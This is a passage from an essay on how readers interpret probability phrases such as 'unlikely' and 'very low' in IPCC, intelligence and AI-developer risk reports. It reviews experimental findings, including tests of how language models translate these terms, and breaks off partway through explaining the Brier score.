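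Governments also use the scales as a bargaining tool. Their delegates must approve each summary for policymakers line by line, and at the 2021 session Saudi Arabia repeatedly challenged wording that was not on the scales. It objected to "unequivocally" in the statement about human influence, and delegates kept the word only after replacing "climate system" with "atmosphere, ocean, and land". Saudi Arabia also argued for "main" over "dominant" because "dominant" was not a calibrated term. Some authors leave findings out of the summary because they expect disputes like these.

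Germany's delegate, by contrast, pushed for a stronger claim, asking why the authors had called it only "virtually certain", and not a fact, that land would continue to warm more than the ocean. The authors replied that natural variability could hide the difference for a while. Without the scale, both arguments would have been about tone, but with it the authors had a reason to refuse a stronger claim as well as a weaker one.

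The IPCC's authors and leaders defend the scheme mainly as consistent and transparent. It lets readers compare findings from fields with very different methods and trace each rating back to the evidence in a chapter. David Spiegelhalter, a Cambridge statistician, told Future Earth that he had a lot of sympathy with the attempt to communicate both probabilities and confidence in the evidence behind them. The complaints are mostly about how authors apply the scales, so they are a better reason to train authors and write clearer sentences than to go back to undefined words.

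### The conditions behind the scheme

The scheme depends on published research. The sixth report had about 60,000 references, and authors must give priority to peer-reviewed work where it exists. "High agreement" therefore describes the findings of many research groups. An AI developer's risk report rests largely on the company's tests of its own models. The developer can still rate that evidence as limited or robust, but its rating for agreement would mostly reflect whether its employees agree with one another. Outside evaluators add a second opinion, but far fewer researchers have studied any one model than have studied global warming.

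The IPCC also relies on a large and varied group of people to choose the words. For the seventh assessment, it has selected 664 authors and review editors, with 10–20 authors per chapter, from nominees put forward by governments and observer organisations. They take three to four years to produce a report. Anthropic's own staff chose the wording of its February and April ratings, which were published two months apart and covered different models.

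The IPCC also makes its review process open. Reviewers sent tens of thousands of comments on Working Group III's part of the sixth report. Authors must accept every comment from outside the IPCC or explain why they didn't, and the IPCC publishes the comments and replies once governments accept the report. METR's reviews of Anthropic's reports are the nearest equivalent in AI. METR had better access to unpublished material than most IPCC reviewers would need, but it is one organisation, and other critics had to work from the public text with no promise of a reply.

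When an AI developer rates the risk from its own model, the people choosing between "very low" and "low" work for the company that sells it. IPCC authors have no product whose release depends on whether a finding is "likely" or "very likely". Many governments do have money at stake, as the 2021 session showed, but their interests conflict, and they negotiate over a text that independent scientists drafted and can defend.

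## Experiments on whether readers agree

Kause and colleagues found that experts who work on IPCC reports often interpret the panel's likelihood terms as probabilities outside the official ranges. Most other readers have never studied those ranges. Since 2009 the psychologist David Budescu and his colleagues have shown members of the public sentences from the reports and asked what probabilities the authors had in mind.

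### Readings of IPCC sentences

For the first experiment, Budescu, Broomell and Por (2009), in *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel*, recruited 223 volunteers from the University of Illinois community, about 60% of them students. Each volunteer read 13 sentences based on the IPCC's 2007 report. For each sentence, they used a slider to mark the probability they thought the authors intended, then the lowest and highest probabilities the authors could have meant.

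A control group saw only the sentences, while a "translation" group could also open the IPCC's table of bands at any time. Two other groups read the sentences in the verbal-numerical format, which puts a number or range beside the likelihood term, as in "very likely (greater than 90%)". One saw the IPCC's full bands, and the other saw narrower ranges within them.

When the text gave no numbers, people took the extreme terms to be closer to 50% than the authors intended. A quarter of the volunteers put "very likely" below 70%, although its band starts at 90%. Even in the translation group, 52% gave a range for "very unlikely" that lay entirely above 10%, the top of its band.

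Budescu's group then surveyed a broader sample of Americans. Respondents read "unlikely" as 44% and "likely" as 54% on average, only ten points apart, according to *Verbal probabilities* (Wintle, Fraser and colleagues, 2019). On average, 21% of their best estimates fell within the IPCC's bands when they saw only words, 19% when they could consult the table, and 30% when the text included the numbers.

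The readings in this survey were also related to people's ideology and their beliefs about climate change. One likely reason is motivated reasoning, since someone who doubts that people are changing the climate may take "very likely" to mean a lower probability. The Illinois experiment had found no consistent pattern like this. In the later survey, numbers in the text improved the readings whatever people believed about the climate, which makes them useful for a divided audience.

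The largest study, in 2014, covered 24 countries and 17 languages. *Improving communication of uncertainty in the IPCC reports* (Budescu, 2016) reports almost 11,000 valid responses to eight IPCC sentences. One group had a table translating the terms into numbers, and the other saw the numbers beside every term. In every sample, readers' interpretations were closer to 50% than the IPCC's definitions. Most people took "very likely" to mean around 70%, according to Fordham Now, the news site of Budescu's university.

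| Term | IPCC band | Median reading in Illinois, no numbers in the text | Median reading in Illinois, numbers in the text | Estimates within the band in 24 countries, separate table | Estimates within the band in 24 countries, numbers in the text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very unlikely | 0–10% | 33% | 17% | 16% | 32% |
| Unlikely | 0–33% | 33% | 24% | 37% | 43% |
| Likely | 66–100% | 67% | 70% | 38% | 48% |
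| Very likely | 90–100% | 86% | 90% | 19% | 37% |

Including numbers in the text roughly doubled the share of accurate readings for the two extreme terms and had a smaller effect on the others. In Illinois, without the numbers, the median reading of "very unlikely" was the same as that of "unlikely".

That 33% is suspiciously high, and the wording of the test may partly explain it. Budescu and colleagues reworded some sentences to get enough with negative terms, so one sentence called it "very unlikely" that heat waves would *not* continue to become more frequent. They then averaged each reader's answers across the three sentences for a term. A reader who understood the term as 5% but missed the "not" in one sentence, and answered 95%, would average 35%. But they found no systematic differences between sentences that used the same term, so double negatives are probably not the whole explanation.

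People's interpretations can be much further from 50% in other settings. *Perceptions of Linguistic Uncertainty by Language Models and Humans* (Belem, Kelly and colleagues, 2024) compared people with language models, and *Rethinking Prospect Theory for LLMs* (2025) lists the human values from that work as 10% for "very unlikely" and 90% for "very likely". The tendency towards 50% in the climate studies is well established, but its size evidently depends on the sentences and the readers.

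### Brackets, links and pop-ups

Wintle and colleagues tested where to put the numbers that define each probability term. They used the ICD 203 scale, whose bands don't overlap, and eight statements from US intelligence reports. Their 924 participants were members of the public, just over half of them Australian, who had earlier signed up to hear about a larger research project. One group saw only the words. A second could click a link to the full scale, a third could hover over a term to see its band in a pop-up, and a fourth saw the band in brackets after the term.

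The participants gave a lowest, best and highest estimate of the probability that the authors meant. Wintle and colleagues then calculated how far each person's range overlapped with the official band:

overlap = width shared by both ranges ÷ total width that the two ranges span.

If someone takes "very unlikely" to mean 1–15% and the band is 5–20%, the two ranges share 10 of the 19 percentage points they cover together, an overlap of 53%. Ranges that do not meet get a negative score.

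| Format | Average overlap with the official band | Best estimates within the band |
|---|---|---|
| Words alone | 32% | 59% |
| Link to the scale | 39% | 64% |
| Pop-up | 40% | 65% |
| Brackets in the text | 66% | 82% |

The link and the pop-up had so little effect partly because about half the people who had them never used them. Those who clicked the link did so for an average of two of the eight statements. In the 24-country study, people opened the IPCC's table about one time in eight. All these people were in studies of what the terms mean, so a journalist or an official reading a long report is unlikely to check the definitions more often. An AI developer that published a scale in an appendix could expect a similarly small benefit.

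Some readers never looked up the definitions, but that explains only part of the gap. Overlap rose to 44% among people who used the link at least once and to 49% among those who used the pop-up, both well short of the 66% for brackets. These people still read many or most of the statements without looking up the band, and someone who sees a definition once may not remember it four statements later.

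Even when the sentence gave the band in brackets, 18% of best estimates fell outside it, and in the 24-country study about 60% did. Some readers may have given their own view of the event instead of the one the sentence expressed. Discomfort with numbers is probably another cause, since people who were more numerate kept closer to the official bands in Wintle and colleagues' experiment.

The IPCC's way of writing its bands may also have confused people. A reader who sees "likely (greater than 66%)" has to work out whether it includes 95%, which the IPCC would also call "very likely". Wintle and colleagues cite an experiment in which people gave less regressive readings when they saw both ends of the range, as in "66–100%", than when they saw only "> 66%".

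The two studies also used different people, sentences and scales, so the gap between 18% and 60% doesn't show that ICD 203 is three times clearer than the IPCC's scale. The comparisons within each study are more trustworthy, because each study assigned people to formats at random. In both, brackets worked clearly better than a separate table.

Readers also notice how wide a range is. In the Illinois experiment, people who saw the IPCC's full band beside "very likely" thought the authors' estimate could vary by 23 points, while those who saw a five-point range thought it could vary by 11. Budescu and colleagues therefore suggested that authors narrow the range where the evidence allows. They could write "likely (66–85%)" for one finding and "likely (80–90%)" for another, so that readers can tell the two apart.

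### Bands built from readers' own usage

Another remedy is to change the definitions to match what people already mean by the terms. *Improving the communication of uncertainty in climate science and intelligence analysis* (Ho, Budescu and colleagues, 2015) built its probability bands this way.

Ho and colleagues used answers from more than 300 Americans in the international climate survey, who had given their lowest, best and highest values for four terms outside any sentence. From these values, the researchers drew a "membership function" for each person and term, a curve showing how well each probability fits the term, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (perfectly). They averaged the curves for each term and put the boundary between two neighbouring terms where their average curves crossed. For example, if 10% fits "very unlikely" better than "unlikely", and 20% fits "unlikely" better, the boundary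 is between 10% and 20%.

| Term | IPCC band | Band from readers' usage |
|---|---|---|
| Very unlikely | 0–10% | 0–15% |
| Unlikely | 0–33% | 15–40% |
| Likely | 66–100% | 40–75% |
| Very likely | 90–100% | 75–100% |

Ho and colleagues then checked both sets of bands against how British and Australian participants read the IPCC sentences. About a quarter of best estimates fell within the IPCC's bands, while between 40% and 50% fell within bands based on American usage, depending on the country and the exact method. The bands based on American usage fit better even though participants had never seen them and could look up the IPCC's.

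The new band for "likely" is hard to accept, though. It starts at 40%, so an author could call an event "likely" while thinking it probably won't happen. The band starts this low because four terms have to cover the whole range from 0 to 100%. With a middle term such as "about as likely as not", it would presumably start higher.

Ho and colleagues' test on intelligence analysts did include a middle term. They asked 34 Canadian analysts how well each probability from 0 to 100%, in steps of ten, fitted each of eight phrases. They used the answers to set a band of probabilities for each phrase, then compared the bands with the judgements of 27 British analysts. On average, 79% of the British judgements agreed with these bands, 53% with the US scale, and 56% with the scale that British Defence Intelligence used at the time. For most phrases, the British analysts' judgements were closer to the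 US scale than to the British one.

The test had 27 participants, so those percentages are rough. But even professionals had trouble with the low terms. Asked which probability best fitted "remote chance", the Canadian analysts answered 23% on average and the British analysts 17%, although the US band for "remote" is 1–5%. The standard deviation was about 31 points in both groups, so some analysts must have chosen very high values and pulled the averages up. A policymaker would still want to know that some analysts read the phrase as meaning a high probability.

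Wintle and colleagues repeated the exercise with 809 members of the public, whose readings matched ICD 203 better than those of the analysts in Ho and colleagues' study. This suggests that redrawing the ICD 203 bands would achieve less than printing them in the text. The studies used different methods, so the comparison doesn't prove that laypeople understand the scale better than professionals. For the IPCC's scale, redrawing the bands and printing the numbers each raised the share of accurate readings from about a quarter to 40% or somewhat more.

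An institution can do both. In 2016 Budescu advised the IPCC to redraw its probability bands to match ordinary usage, remove the overlaps and put a numerical range beside every likelihood term. The IPCC has so far not adopted this advice.

Bands based on ordinary usage are too wide at the ends of the scale to distinguish between rare events, because people read extreme terms loosely. "Very unlikely" at 0–15% covers both one chance in a million and one in seven. Surgeons have the same difficulty when they describe the risks of an operation, which may all be small but differ greatly. Laypeople who tried to find separate phrases for ten such probabilities couldn't do it. Wintle and colleagues suggest reserving some terms for bands as narrow as 0–5% or even 0–1%, which means overriding people's intuitions. Numbers in the text would then be even more necessary, because readers would not guess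 the definitions.

### Why writers still send words

Experts avoid numbers even though numbers are much clearer than words. People tend to prefer words when they give a probability and numbers when they receive one, which psychologists call the communication preference paradox.

Self-protection is one reason for vague wording, as it was for the Canadian analysts who feared that managers would score their performance. A forecaster who says a project will "probably" succeed can defend herself after almost any result, but if she says 90% every time and half of her projects fail, she will look bad. The person deciding whether to fund the project, however, benefits from a more precise forecast.

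People sometimes choose words over numbers even when they have nothing to hide. In the first two experiments in *Do people really prefer verbal probabilities?*, participants used numbers more often when the uncertainty was based on frequencies, such as how often an event had happened before. They used words more often when it came from gaps in their own knowledge or from the nature of a particular case. The difference was much smaller in a third experiment, which held the precision of the information constant. This suggests that people choose words largely because what they know is vague.

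Words may also be better for a forecaster's reputation, depending on what happens. *Cultivating credibility with probability words and numbers* (Collins and Mandel, 2019) confirmed an earlier finding that forecasters who gave a low probability to an event that then happened kept more credibility if they had used a number. When the event did not happen, forecasters who had used words kept more credibility. The format made no difference for high-probability forecasts. Events with a truly low probability usually don't happen, so words may be better for the reputation of someone who regularly makes such forecasts, even though numbers would protect it in the rare but most important case where the event happens.

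Writers have good reasons besides self-interest to use words instead of numbers. If ten experts' estimates of a risk range from 2% to 30% and average 9%, publishing "9%" would suggest that they had measured something and agreed on the result. "Unlikely" gives the general direction and signals that the estimate is imprecise. Budescu and colleagues, who favour numbers, grant that words can bridge disagreements among authors and signal that no single value would adequately represent the uncertainty. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (2025) adds that speakers can rarely compute precise probabilities, so words help them approximate how confident they are. A reader who distrusts false precision may have good reason to trust a report that uses "unlikely" more than one that gives 9%. People's preference for receiving numbers also weakens when nobody knows the probability precisely.

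Like Anthropic's reason for giving no number in its pilot report, this is an argument against "9%" but not much of one against "2–30%". Each reader of "unlikely" has to imagine a range, which may be much wider than the one the experts had in mind. According to *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty*, people use and understand "possible" to mean any probability from 17% to 89%. Budescu and colleagues doubt that the IPCC's authors disagreed nearly as much about their findings as readers did about the words. The verbal-numerical format keeps whatever the word conveys and also states the range.

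Writers can get used to the numbers too. Between 2004 and 2011, Alan Barnes, who recorded the Canadian analysts' worries about numbers, had a Canadian intelligence unit put a score out of ten after its likelihood terms, as in "very unlikely (1/10)". According to Wintle and colleagues, analysts resisted at first, but Barnes reported that they became accustomed to the numbers and that the unit paid more attention to its judgements as a result. Barnes had promoted the scheme himself, so he was not a neutral observer, but the unit used it for eight years, which is long enough to show that it was workable.

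### Language models as readers and writers

Language models can now draft and review risk reports, so how they interpret likelihood terms also matters. If a developer's staff write "unlikely" to mean 10%, a model summarises the report, and a regulator reads the word as 30%, both the people and the model may have contributed to the difference.

Early results were mixed. *An Evaluation of Estimative Uncertainty in Large Language Models* (Tang, Shen and Kejriwal, 2024) compared GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 with a survey of 123 people on 17 expressions. GPT-3.5's answers differed significantly from people's on 11 expressions, and GPT-4's differed on 12. GPT-4 matched people on "almost certain" and "about even", but its median for "likely" was 15 points away from theirs. Both models are now several generations old.

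In August 2026, Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic tested 19 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5, for *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?*. Each model gave a probability for each of eleven terms ten times, and the researchers compared the answers with averages from 20 older studies of people. On average, the models ranked the terms in the same order as people and closely matched them on "impossible", "even chance" and "certain". The models tended to give the other terms higher probabilities than people do. The largest gap was for "possible", at about 51% for the models and 37% for people.

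If a model uses "unlikely" for a 25% chance and readers take the word to mean 18% (both figures are invented), they will underestimate the risk. The bias seemed about two points larger for negative terms such as "unlikely" than for positive ones such as "likely", but Petridis and colleagues regard this difference as unproven.

They also tested whether each model was consistent with itself. A model received a number between 0 and 100 and supplied a suitable word. In a separate query, it received its own word and supplied a number. A model that always answered 50 would be off by 25 points on average.

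| Model | Average difference between the first and last number |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 4.5 points |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.6 points |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 15.0 points |
| Mistral-7B | 27.0 points |

A small difference is unavoidable because there are fewer common phrases than numbers. The larger models from the main developers did well, but several small ones did worse than answering 50 every time, and chance could explain all of Mistral-7B's results. A developer that uses a small, cheap model to summarise or translate risk statements could therefore change their meaning without anyone noticing. Asking for an explanation made most models' answers more stable but increased the differences between models.

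These tests presented each term on its own, but a model reviewing a report has to interpret the term in a claim that it may have its own information about. Belem and colleagues asked models to judge how certain another speaker was about a statement, regardless of what the models themselves knew. Seven of the ten models gave roughly human answers overall, but their answers depended much more than people's did on whether the statement was true. A model would tend to read "likely" as a higher probability when it believed the claim. This is a weakness in a reviewer, which has to establish what the authors meant before deciding whether they were right.

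A model may also use a word differently from how it defines it. Duan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?*, collected the values people assigned to 115 expressions of uncertainty and used them to predict whether models' answers to test questions were correct. For example, answers a model called "probably" right should have been correct more often than those it called "possibly" right. For GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3.1, these predictions were better than chance in seven of eight combinations of model and question set. The exception was GPT-4o on a set of school mathematics problems, where they were worse than chance.

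Duan and colleagues then estimated new values for each model from how often its answers were right when it used a particular expression. If a model's "very likely" answers were correct 70% of the time, the expression would mean roughly 70% when that model used it. This improved the predictions, but it requires many questions with known answers. Nobody has a comparable set of AI catastrophes and near-misses for estimating what probability "very unlikely" corresponds to in a model's risk report. The developer can instead give the model a scale and require a range beside each term, then have a person check both.

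### What carries over to AI risk reports

None of these experiments used sentences from AI developers' risk reports or system cards, but the climate and intelligence results still support some predictions about them. People differed widely over ordinary likelihood terms in 24 countries and on both subjects, and putting numbers in the text reduced the differences on both. Readers would probably also disagree about "unlikely" in a system card, where the subject is less familiar and the developer has published no scale defining the term.

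The size of the misunderstanding is much harder to predict. Like Wark's survey, these experiments left out "very low", "low" and "cannot rule out". Readers may not treat "low" like "unlikely", since some will take it to include the severity of the harm. Readers of AI risk reports may be more numerate than the public, which should help. But many will have strong views about the companies, which could affect their interpretations, just as beliefs about climate change affected how people read IPCC statements.

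Regressive reading may also affect AI developers' reassurances differently from the IPCC's warnings. Budescu told Verma, Howgego and Padma that cautious readings could weaken the IPCC's message, because people would underestimate the likelihood of some of the events. This applies when an institution warns that harm is "very likely". When a developer says that a catastrophe is "very unlikely", a regressive reader will think it more probable than the developer meant. A company that believes the risk is 0.1% therefore has a selfish reason to publish the number, since a reader who sees only the words could easily imagine a risk a hundred times greater.

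The experiments can't show how people understand very small probabilities, such as 0.1%. The lowest IPCC band tested was 0–10%, and the lowest ICD 203 band in Wintle and colleagues' test of formats was 5–20%. The slider in the Illinois experiment was 11.5 centimetres long, so the distance between 0 and 0.1% was about a tenth of a millimetre.

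## Experiments on what phrases convey besides probability

Budescu and Wintle and their colleagues asked readers to translate probability phrases into numbers. Readers also use a phrase to guess whether they should act and whether the speaker is holding something back. So the same phrase can get different numbers in different sentences, and two phrases given the same number can lead readers to different choices.

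### Worse outcomes

People tend to assign a higher probability to the same word when it describes the chance of a more serious illness. Weber and Hilton, in *Contextual Effects in the Interpretations of Probability Words* (1990), traced such differences to the event's perceived severity and base rate (how common people think it is in general). They also found strong effects of context that neither factor explained.

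Base rates make it hard to study how an event's severity affects the probability people read into a phrase. *Base rate effects on the interpretations of probability and frequency expressions* reports two experiments, one with professional weather forecasters and one with students, in which people gave "possible" and stronger terms a higher probability when the event was more common. Serious illnesses are usually rarer than mild ones. If people give the same number for a "possible" cold and a "possible" brain tumour, severity may have raised the second number while rarity lowered it.

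Bonnefon and Villejoubert avoided this problem in *Tactful or Doubtful?* by choosing two conditions, insomnia and deafness, that each had an incidence of about 4% in France. Their 810 participants imagined a family doctor telling them that they would "possibly" suffer from each condition soon. They rated how well each probability from 10% to 100%, in steps of ten, matched what the doctor thought. They also chose whether the doctor said "possibly" because he was unsure or because he wanted to break the news tactfully. The table gives the average of the probabilities that participants thought fitted best.

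| Why the doctor said "possibly" | Insomnia | Deafness |
|---|---|---|
| He was unsure | 57% (669 people) | 55% (324 people) |
| He was being tactful | 71% (141 people) | 74% (486 people) |
| All participants | 59% | 67% |

Participants rated deafness eight points higher than insomnia overall, apparently because 60% thought the doctor was being tactful about deafness, compared with 17% for insomnia. Someone who thinks a doctor is softening bad news has good reason to assume it is worse than it sounds.

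Weber and Hilton had instead suggested a "worry effect", in which severe events draw people's attention to higher probabilities. A third possibility is that people deliberately choose a number near the top of a vague word's range, because underestimating a serious danger usually does more harm than overestimating it. Both explanations predict that deafness should get a higher number even from people who think the doctor is simply unsure. But the 295 participants who thought he was unsure about both conditions gave almost identical answers, 57% for insomnia and 56% for deafness.

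This is good but not conclusive evidence for tact. The participants sorted themselves into these groups, and those who gave the same reason for both conditions may have been those who saw the least difference between them. A stronger test would be to tell participants why the doctor hedged, assigning the reason at random. Bonnefon and Villejoubert also excluded 131 people who considered insomnia worse news than deafness, so the average effect in the general population may be smaller.

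Tact is a less plausible explanation when the subject is a flood or a storm, and findings on such subjects conflict. Patt and Schrag, in *Using Specific Language to Describe Risk and Probability*, reported the opposite effect. People read a word as a lower probability when the outcome was worse, perhaps because they expected writers to exaggerate serious dangers and adjusted for it. Harris and Corner disputed this result in 2011 and sided with Weber and Hilton.

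Readers will probably take "unlikely" to mean a somewhat higher probability when it describes a catastrophe than when it describes a brief service outage, but the size of the difference is unknown. An eight-point gap for "possibly" is weak evidence of the gap for "very unlikely". An AI catastrophe also has no track record, so readers who rely on base rates may instead treat the chance as almost zero. A developer that uses "unlikely" for both events in one report shouldn't assume that readers will infer the same probability each time.

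Numbers do not eliminate the influence of context. In *The interpretation of "likely" depends on context, but "70%" is 70% — right?*, Windschitl and Weber gave people experts' numerical forecasts and asked them to rate, on scales without numbers, how certain the events felt. The ratings still varied with the context. People also rate a given number, such as 1 in 1,000, as a larger chance when the hazard could be catastrophic. But a reader who finds 1 in 1,000 alarming still knows which probability the writer meant, and can disagree with it.

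### "A small chance" and "unlikely"

Two phrases can describe the same probability but differ in directionality, which is whether they draw attention to the event happening (positive) or not happening (negative). If a doctor says "there is a small chance the treatment will work, because", the patient expects a reason for hope, such as that the treatment has helped similar people. If the doctor says "it is unlikely to work, because", the patient expects to hear what is wrong with the treatment.

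In a 1999 study by the psychologists Karl Teigen and Wibecke Brun, people read about a treatment whose chance of success was described in phrases that all meant roughly 30%. When the phrase was positive, 90% of them recommended the treatment, compared with 32% when it was negative.

Directionality can carry real information. If the phrases conveyed only a probability, a gap of 58 percentage points would make no sense. Juanchich, Teigen and Villejoubert found in 2010 that speakers use negative phrases when they compare a probability with a higher one, for instance to lower someone's expectations. A listener who hears "unlikely" can then reasonably infer that the chance is lower than she had supposed. But this inference depends on the speaker being candid. Someone who wants a particular decision can choose the phrase that favours it without saying anything false.

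A developer that puts the chance of serious misuse at 10% could describe it as "a small chance" or as "unlikely". The first wording encourages readers to ask about safeguards instead of moving on, as they might after reading "unlikely". Anthropic's "very low but not negligible" probably has both effects, since "very low" plays down the danger and "but not negligible" draws attention back to it. "Cannot rule out" draws attention to the possibility that the dangerous capability is present, which may make it sound more probable than the developer thinks.

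Collins and Mandel note that percentages also have a direction, and that even low ones tend to point towards the event happening. Replacing "unlikely" with "a 5% chance" might therefore alarm readers. *When Unlikely Outcomes Occur*, by Jenkins, Harris and Lark, describes two experiments that suggest this is not the main effect. In one, people were more willing to take a medicine when numbers were given for its side effects, which all had probabilities of 14% or less. In the other, the chances of a volcanic eruption were much higher, such as 73–83%, and more people recommended evacuation when they saw numerical ranges than when they saw words. Regressive reading would produce both results, because vague words make small risks seem larger and large risks seem smaller.

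### Attaching a word to an outcome

In another kind of experiment, people start with the probabilities and choose an outcome that fits a word. For example, they see a chart of how far floodwater has spread in the past and complete the sentence "It is unlikely that the floodwater will extend __ km."

Suppose a chart shows that past floods reached between 1 and 7 km, and that few reached 6 or 7 km. Either of those two distances would fit a sentence about how far a flood is "unlikely" to reach. But Jenkins and colleagues explain that people tend to write a distance greater than any on the chart. They use "unlikely" for something that has never happened and, judging by the chart, has a probability of 0%. The effect did not appear when the sentence gave a numerical probability instead.

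This seems to contradict the climate experiments, in which people translated "unlikely" into 33% or even 44%, but the tasks were different. A person who has to name an unlikely outcome may look for a clear example, such as an unprecedented flood. Someone who has to put a number on the word is more likely to stay near the middle of the scale. This is a problem for anyone writing a risk report, because readers may give "unlikely" a high number when asked and still be unprepared for the event.

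Juanchich et al. describe how people also attach "possible" to extreme outcomes, and Teigen and colleagues found the same for "can". If most laptop batteries in a test last four hours and a few last six, people will say that the battery "can" last six. For "will" and "certain", people often choose the smallest outcome on the chart instead, although that exact outcome may have only a 5–10% chance.

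Some of these choices make sense if people mentally add "at least" or "up to" to the amount. Floodwater that has always spread at least 1 km will almost certainly do so again, even if it rarely stops at exactly 1 km. An advertiser who says a battery "can" last six hours is also telling the truth, and misleads only listeners who expect six hours from their own battery.

AI developers often use "could" and "can" when they describe threats. Readers of "the model could help someone attack a power grid" probably imagine the worst attack, while the writer may have meant a local blackout. Writers can fix this by stating the severity, which a likelihood scale alone does not convey.

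The extremity effect also complicates the case for the verbal-numerical format. Jenkins and colleagues report that people still tend to choose impossible outcomes when the word comes first, as in "unlikely (20%)". Putting the number first, as in "20% likelihood (unlikely)", nearly eliminates the effect. A conference paper, *‘Unlikely’ Outcomes Might Never Occur, But What About ‘Unlikely (20% Chance)’ Outcomes?*, also tested highlighting certain outcomes, but this did not change people's choices.

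### When the unlikely event happens

An event with a 20% chance should happen one time in five, so a single occurrence is weak evidence against the forecaster. Jenkins and colleagues tested whether people see it that way. In their first experiment, 291 people read a volcanologist's forecast that lava would travel 3.5 km from an erupting volcano. One group read that this was "unlikely", another that it had a "20% likelihood", and two groups read both expressions, in opposite orders. Participants rated the volcanologist's knowledge and trustworthiness, learned that the lava had gone further than 3.5 km, and rated her again.

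The forecaster's credibility fell in every group, most when she had written "unlikely" and least when she had written "20% likelihood". She lost significantly more credibility with "unlikely (20% likelihood)" than with the number alone, so adding the number in brackets did not fully offset the effect of the word. The format explained about 8% of the variation in her loss of credibility and about 22% of the variation in how correct people thought her forecast had been.

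The next experiment, with 243 people, replaced the volcano with a flood or a forest fire and tested a range. A forecast of "10–30% likelihood" preserved the forecaster's credibility as well as "20% likelihood" did, and both did better than "unlikely". In a third experiment, 246 people saw a forecast of 20%, 10–30% or 15–25%, and the differences were too small to be reliable. These results should reassure experts who worry that an honest range will make them look incompetent, at least for ranges of this width. It is much less clear that they apply to Anthropic's August estimates for novel weapons, where the top of the range was 400 times the bottom.

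These experiments show more about opinions than about behaviour. In the first two, format had no significant effect on whether people would evacuate a city or how much they would pay for home insurance after the surprise. Many participants wanted to evacuate just in case, a choice that had no consequences for them because the disaster was imaginary.

Collins and Mandel found that words did more for a forecaster's credibility than numbers when a low-probability event failed to happen, and they looked to directionality for an explanation. Their participants read about a financial adviser who said that a company's stock was "unlikely" to rise substantially, or had about a 25% chance of doing so. In the story, the participant did not buy the stock. If it then rose, the adviser who had said "unlikely" was judged more harshly, because the word had sounded like advice not to buy. If the stock fell,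 that advice seemed good.

The 601 participants in the second of these experiments took the words as advice. They rated "unlikely" as clearer about what to do than about how probable the rise was, and the percentage as clearer about the probability than about what to do. Those who read "unlikely" thought it meant 48% on average, which made a rise in the stock almost as likely as not, yet they still rated the adviser lower when the stock rose. Once Collins and Mandel accounted for how clear the implied advice was and whether it had turned out well, the numerical error of the forecast no longer helped to predict credibility.

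They suggest separating forecasts from advice, with numbers for the forecast and reasoned arguments for the advice. AI risk reports often mix the two. A rating of "very low" sounds like a judgement that releasing the model is acceptable, even before the developer has argued for it. If the developer gave a probability first and then explained why the benefits justified the risk, a reader could accept one and reject the other. After an accident, it would also be easier to tell whether the estimate had been wrong or the developer had knowingly taken a bad risk.

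### Speakers with an interest in the answer

The doctor in Bonnefon and Villejoubert's experiment hedged out of kindness, which is common in ordinary speech. Bonnefon and Villejoubert cite a count of 787 probability terms per 20,000 words of American English, and 39% of those terms served to spare someone's feelings or dignity, not to express doubt. For example, "You might be misinformed" is usually a polite way of telling people they are wrong.

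Readers of a company's risk report also have to guess its motive, which may be less kind than a doctor's. They may read "cannot rule out" as close to an admission if they think the company is breaking bad news gently, but discount the phrase if they think the company is advertising its model's power. The experiment with the doctor suggests that such guesses can change the probability a reader infers by 14 to 19 points, but it tested only the word "possibly", and patients may trust their family doctor more than the public trusts AI companies.

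Motives can also affect the person choosing the word. *Motivated reasoning and verbal vs. numerical probability assessment* (Piercey, 2009) studied this in an accounting setting, where people often want to reach a particular conclusion. Piercey predicted that they would defend an optimistic phrase such as "somewhat possible" by keeping open the option of redefining it if things went badly. They could then say that the phrase had meant something else, or had covered more than it seemed to, while keeping some link to the original meaning. His experiment supported this. People's verbal assessments were more biased towards the conclusion they preferred than their numerical ones, and they considered the verbal assessments easier to justify.

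That combination is troubling because an assessor who feels her rating is well justified has little reason to check it. The meaning of a number is harder to stretch, though she can still choose one that is too low.

In his earlier dissertation on auditors, *Somewhat Possible or Substantial Doubt?* (2006), Piercey also reported that requiring auditors to document an assessment could have unintended effects when they expressed the risk in words. If a regulator made developers explain their ratings in writing but let them leave the words undefined, it should not assume that the explanations would correct the bias.

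Like these auditors, staff at AI developers choose among undefined words and have a stake in the result. But Piercey did not study AI developers, and a similar incentive is not evidence that their staff behave the same way. Many people also work on a risk report before publication, sometimes including outside reviewers such as METR, who can object to a convenient word.

Anthropic's behaviour in August does not fit the pattern well. A company that wanted to exploit a vague word could have said that "very low" had always allowed for incidents like those it had just discovered. Instead, Anthropic raised its rating for misalignment and retroactively raised its February rating for non-novel weapons. Neither one candid correction nor the incentive proves whether its other ratings are biased. Outsiders could judge this better if the company had defined "very low" before the incidents.

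### Readers and confidence levels

Readers may take "low confidence" beside a likelihood term as a comment on the evidence, as the writer intended, or misread it as a statement about the event. If they take it to mean "improbable", it should lower their estimates for every event, whatever the likelihood term. If they take it as a reason to doubt the term, it should move their estimates towards 50%, down for a "likely" event but up for a "very unlikely" one.

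In the survey of IPCC experts by Kause and colleagues, medium confidence moved the experts' ranges for "very unlikely" up towards the middle, which fits the second pattern better. But the survey did not pair either likelihood term with low confidence, and its respondents knew far more about the IPCC's system than most readers do, so it cannot show whether the public hears "low confidence" as "improbable". To test this directly, researchers could show different groups the same likely and unlikely events, change only the confidence level, and ask for the probability of each event.

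The two mistakes would have opposite effects on a developer's reassurance. Suppose a report rates a catastrophe "very unlikely" and adds that confidence in the rating is low. A reader who makes the first mistake will be reassured by the warning about weak evidence, taking it to mean that the catastrophe is even less likely. A reader who makes the second will raise her estimate. She may well be right to do so, but how far she raises it will depend on her guess about which probabilities "low confidence" allows. The developer could remove much of that guesswork by giving the range of probabilities it considers plausible, such as 0.1–5%, and explaining in a separate sentence what evidence is missing.

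## Scored forecasts and the value of finer distinctions

A developer could replace "very low" with several narrower terms, but this would help readers only if its staff could tell those levels of probability apart. Kent thought the evidence rarely justified eleven levels, and researchers have since tested that belief on large sets of forecasts with known outcomes.

### Scoring a forecast

The usual measure of accuracy is the Brier score. For a yes-or-no question it is

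score = (forecast − outcome)²,

where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. A forecaster who gives an event a 60% chance scores

(0.6 − 1)² = 0.16 if it happens, or
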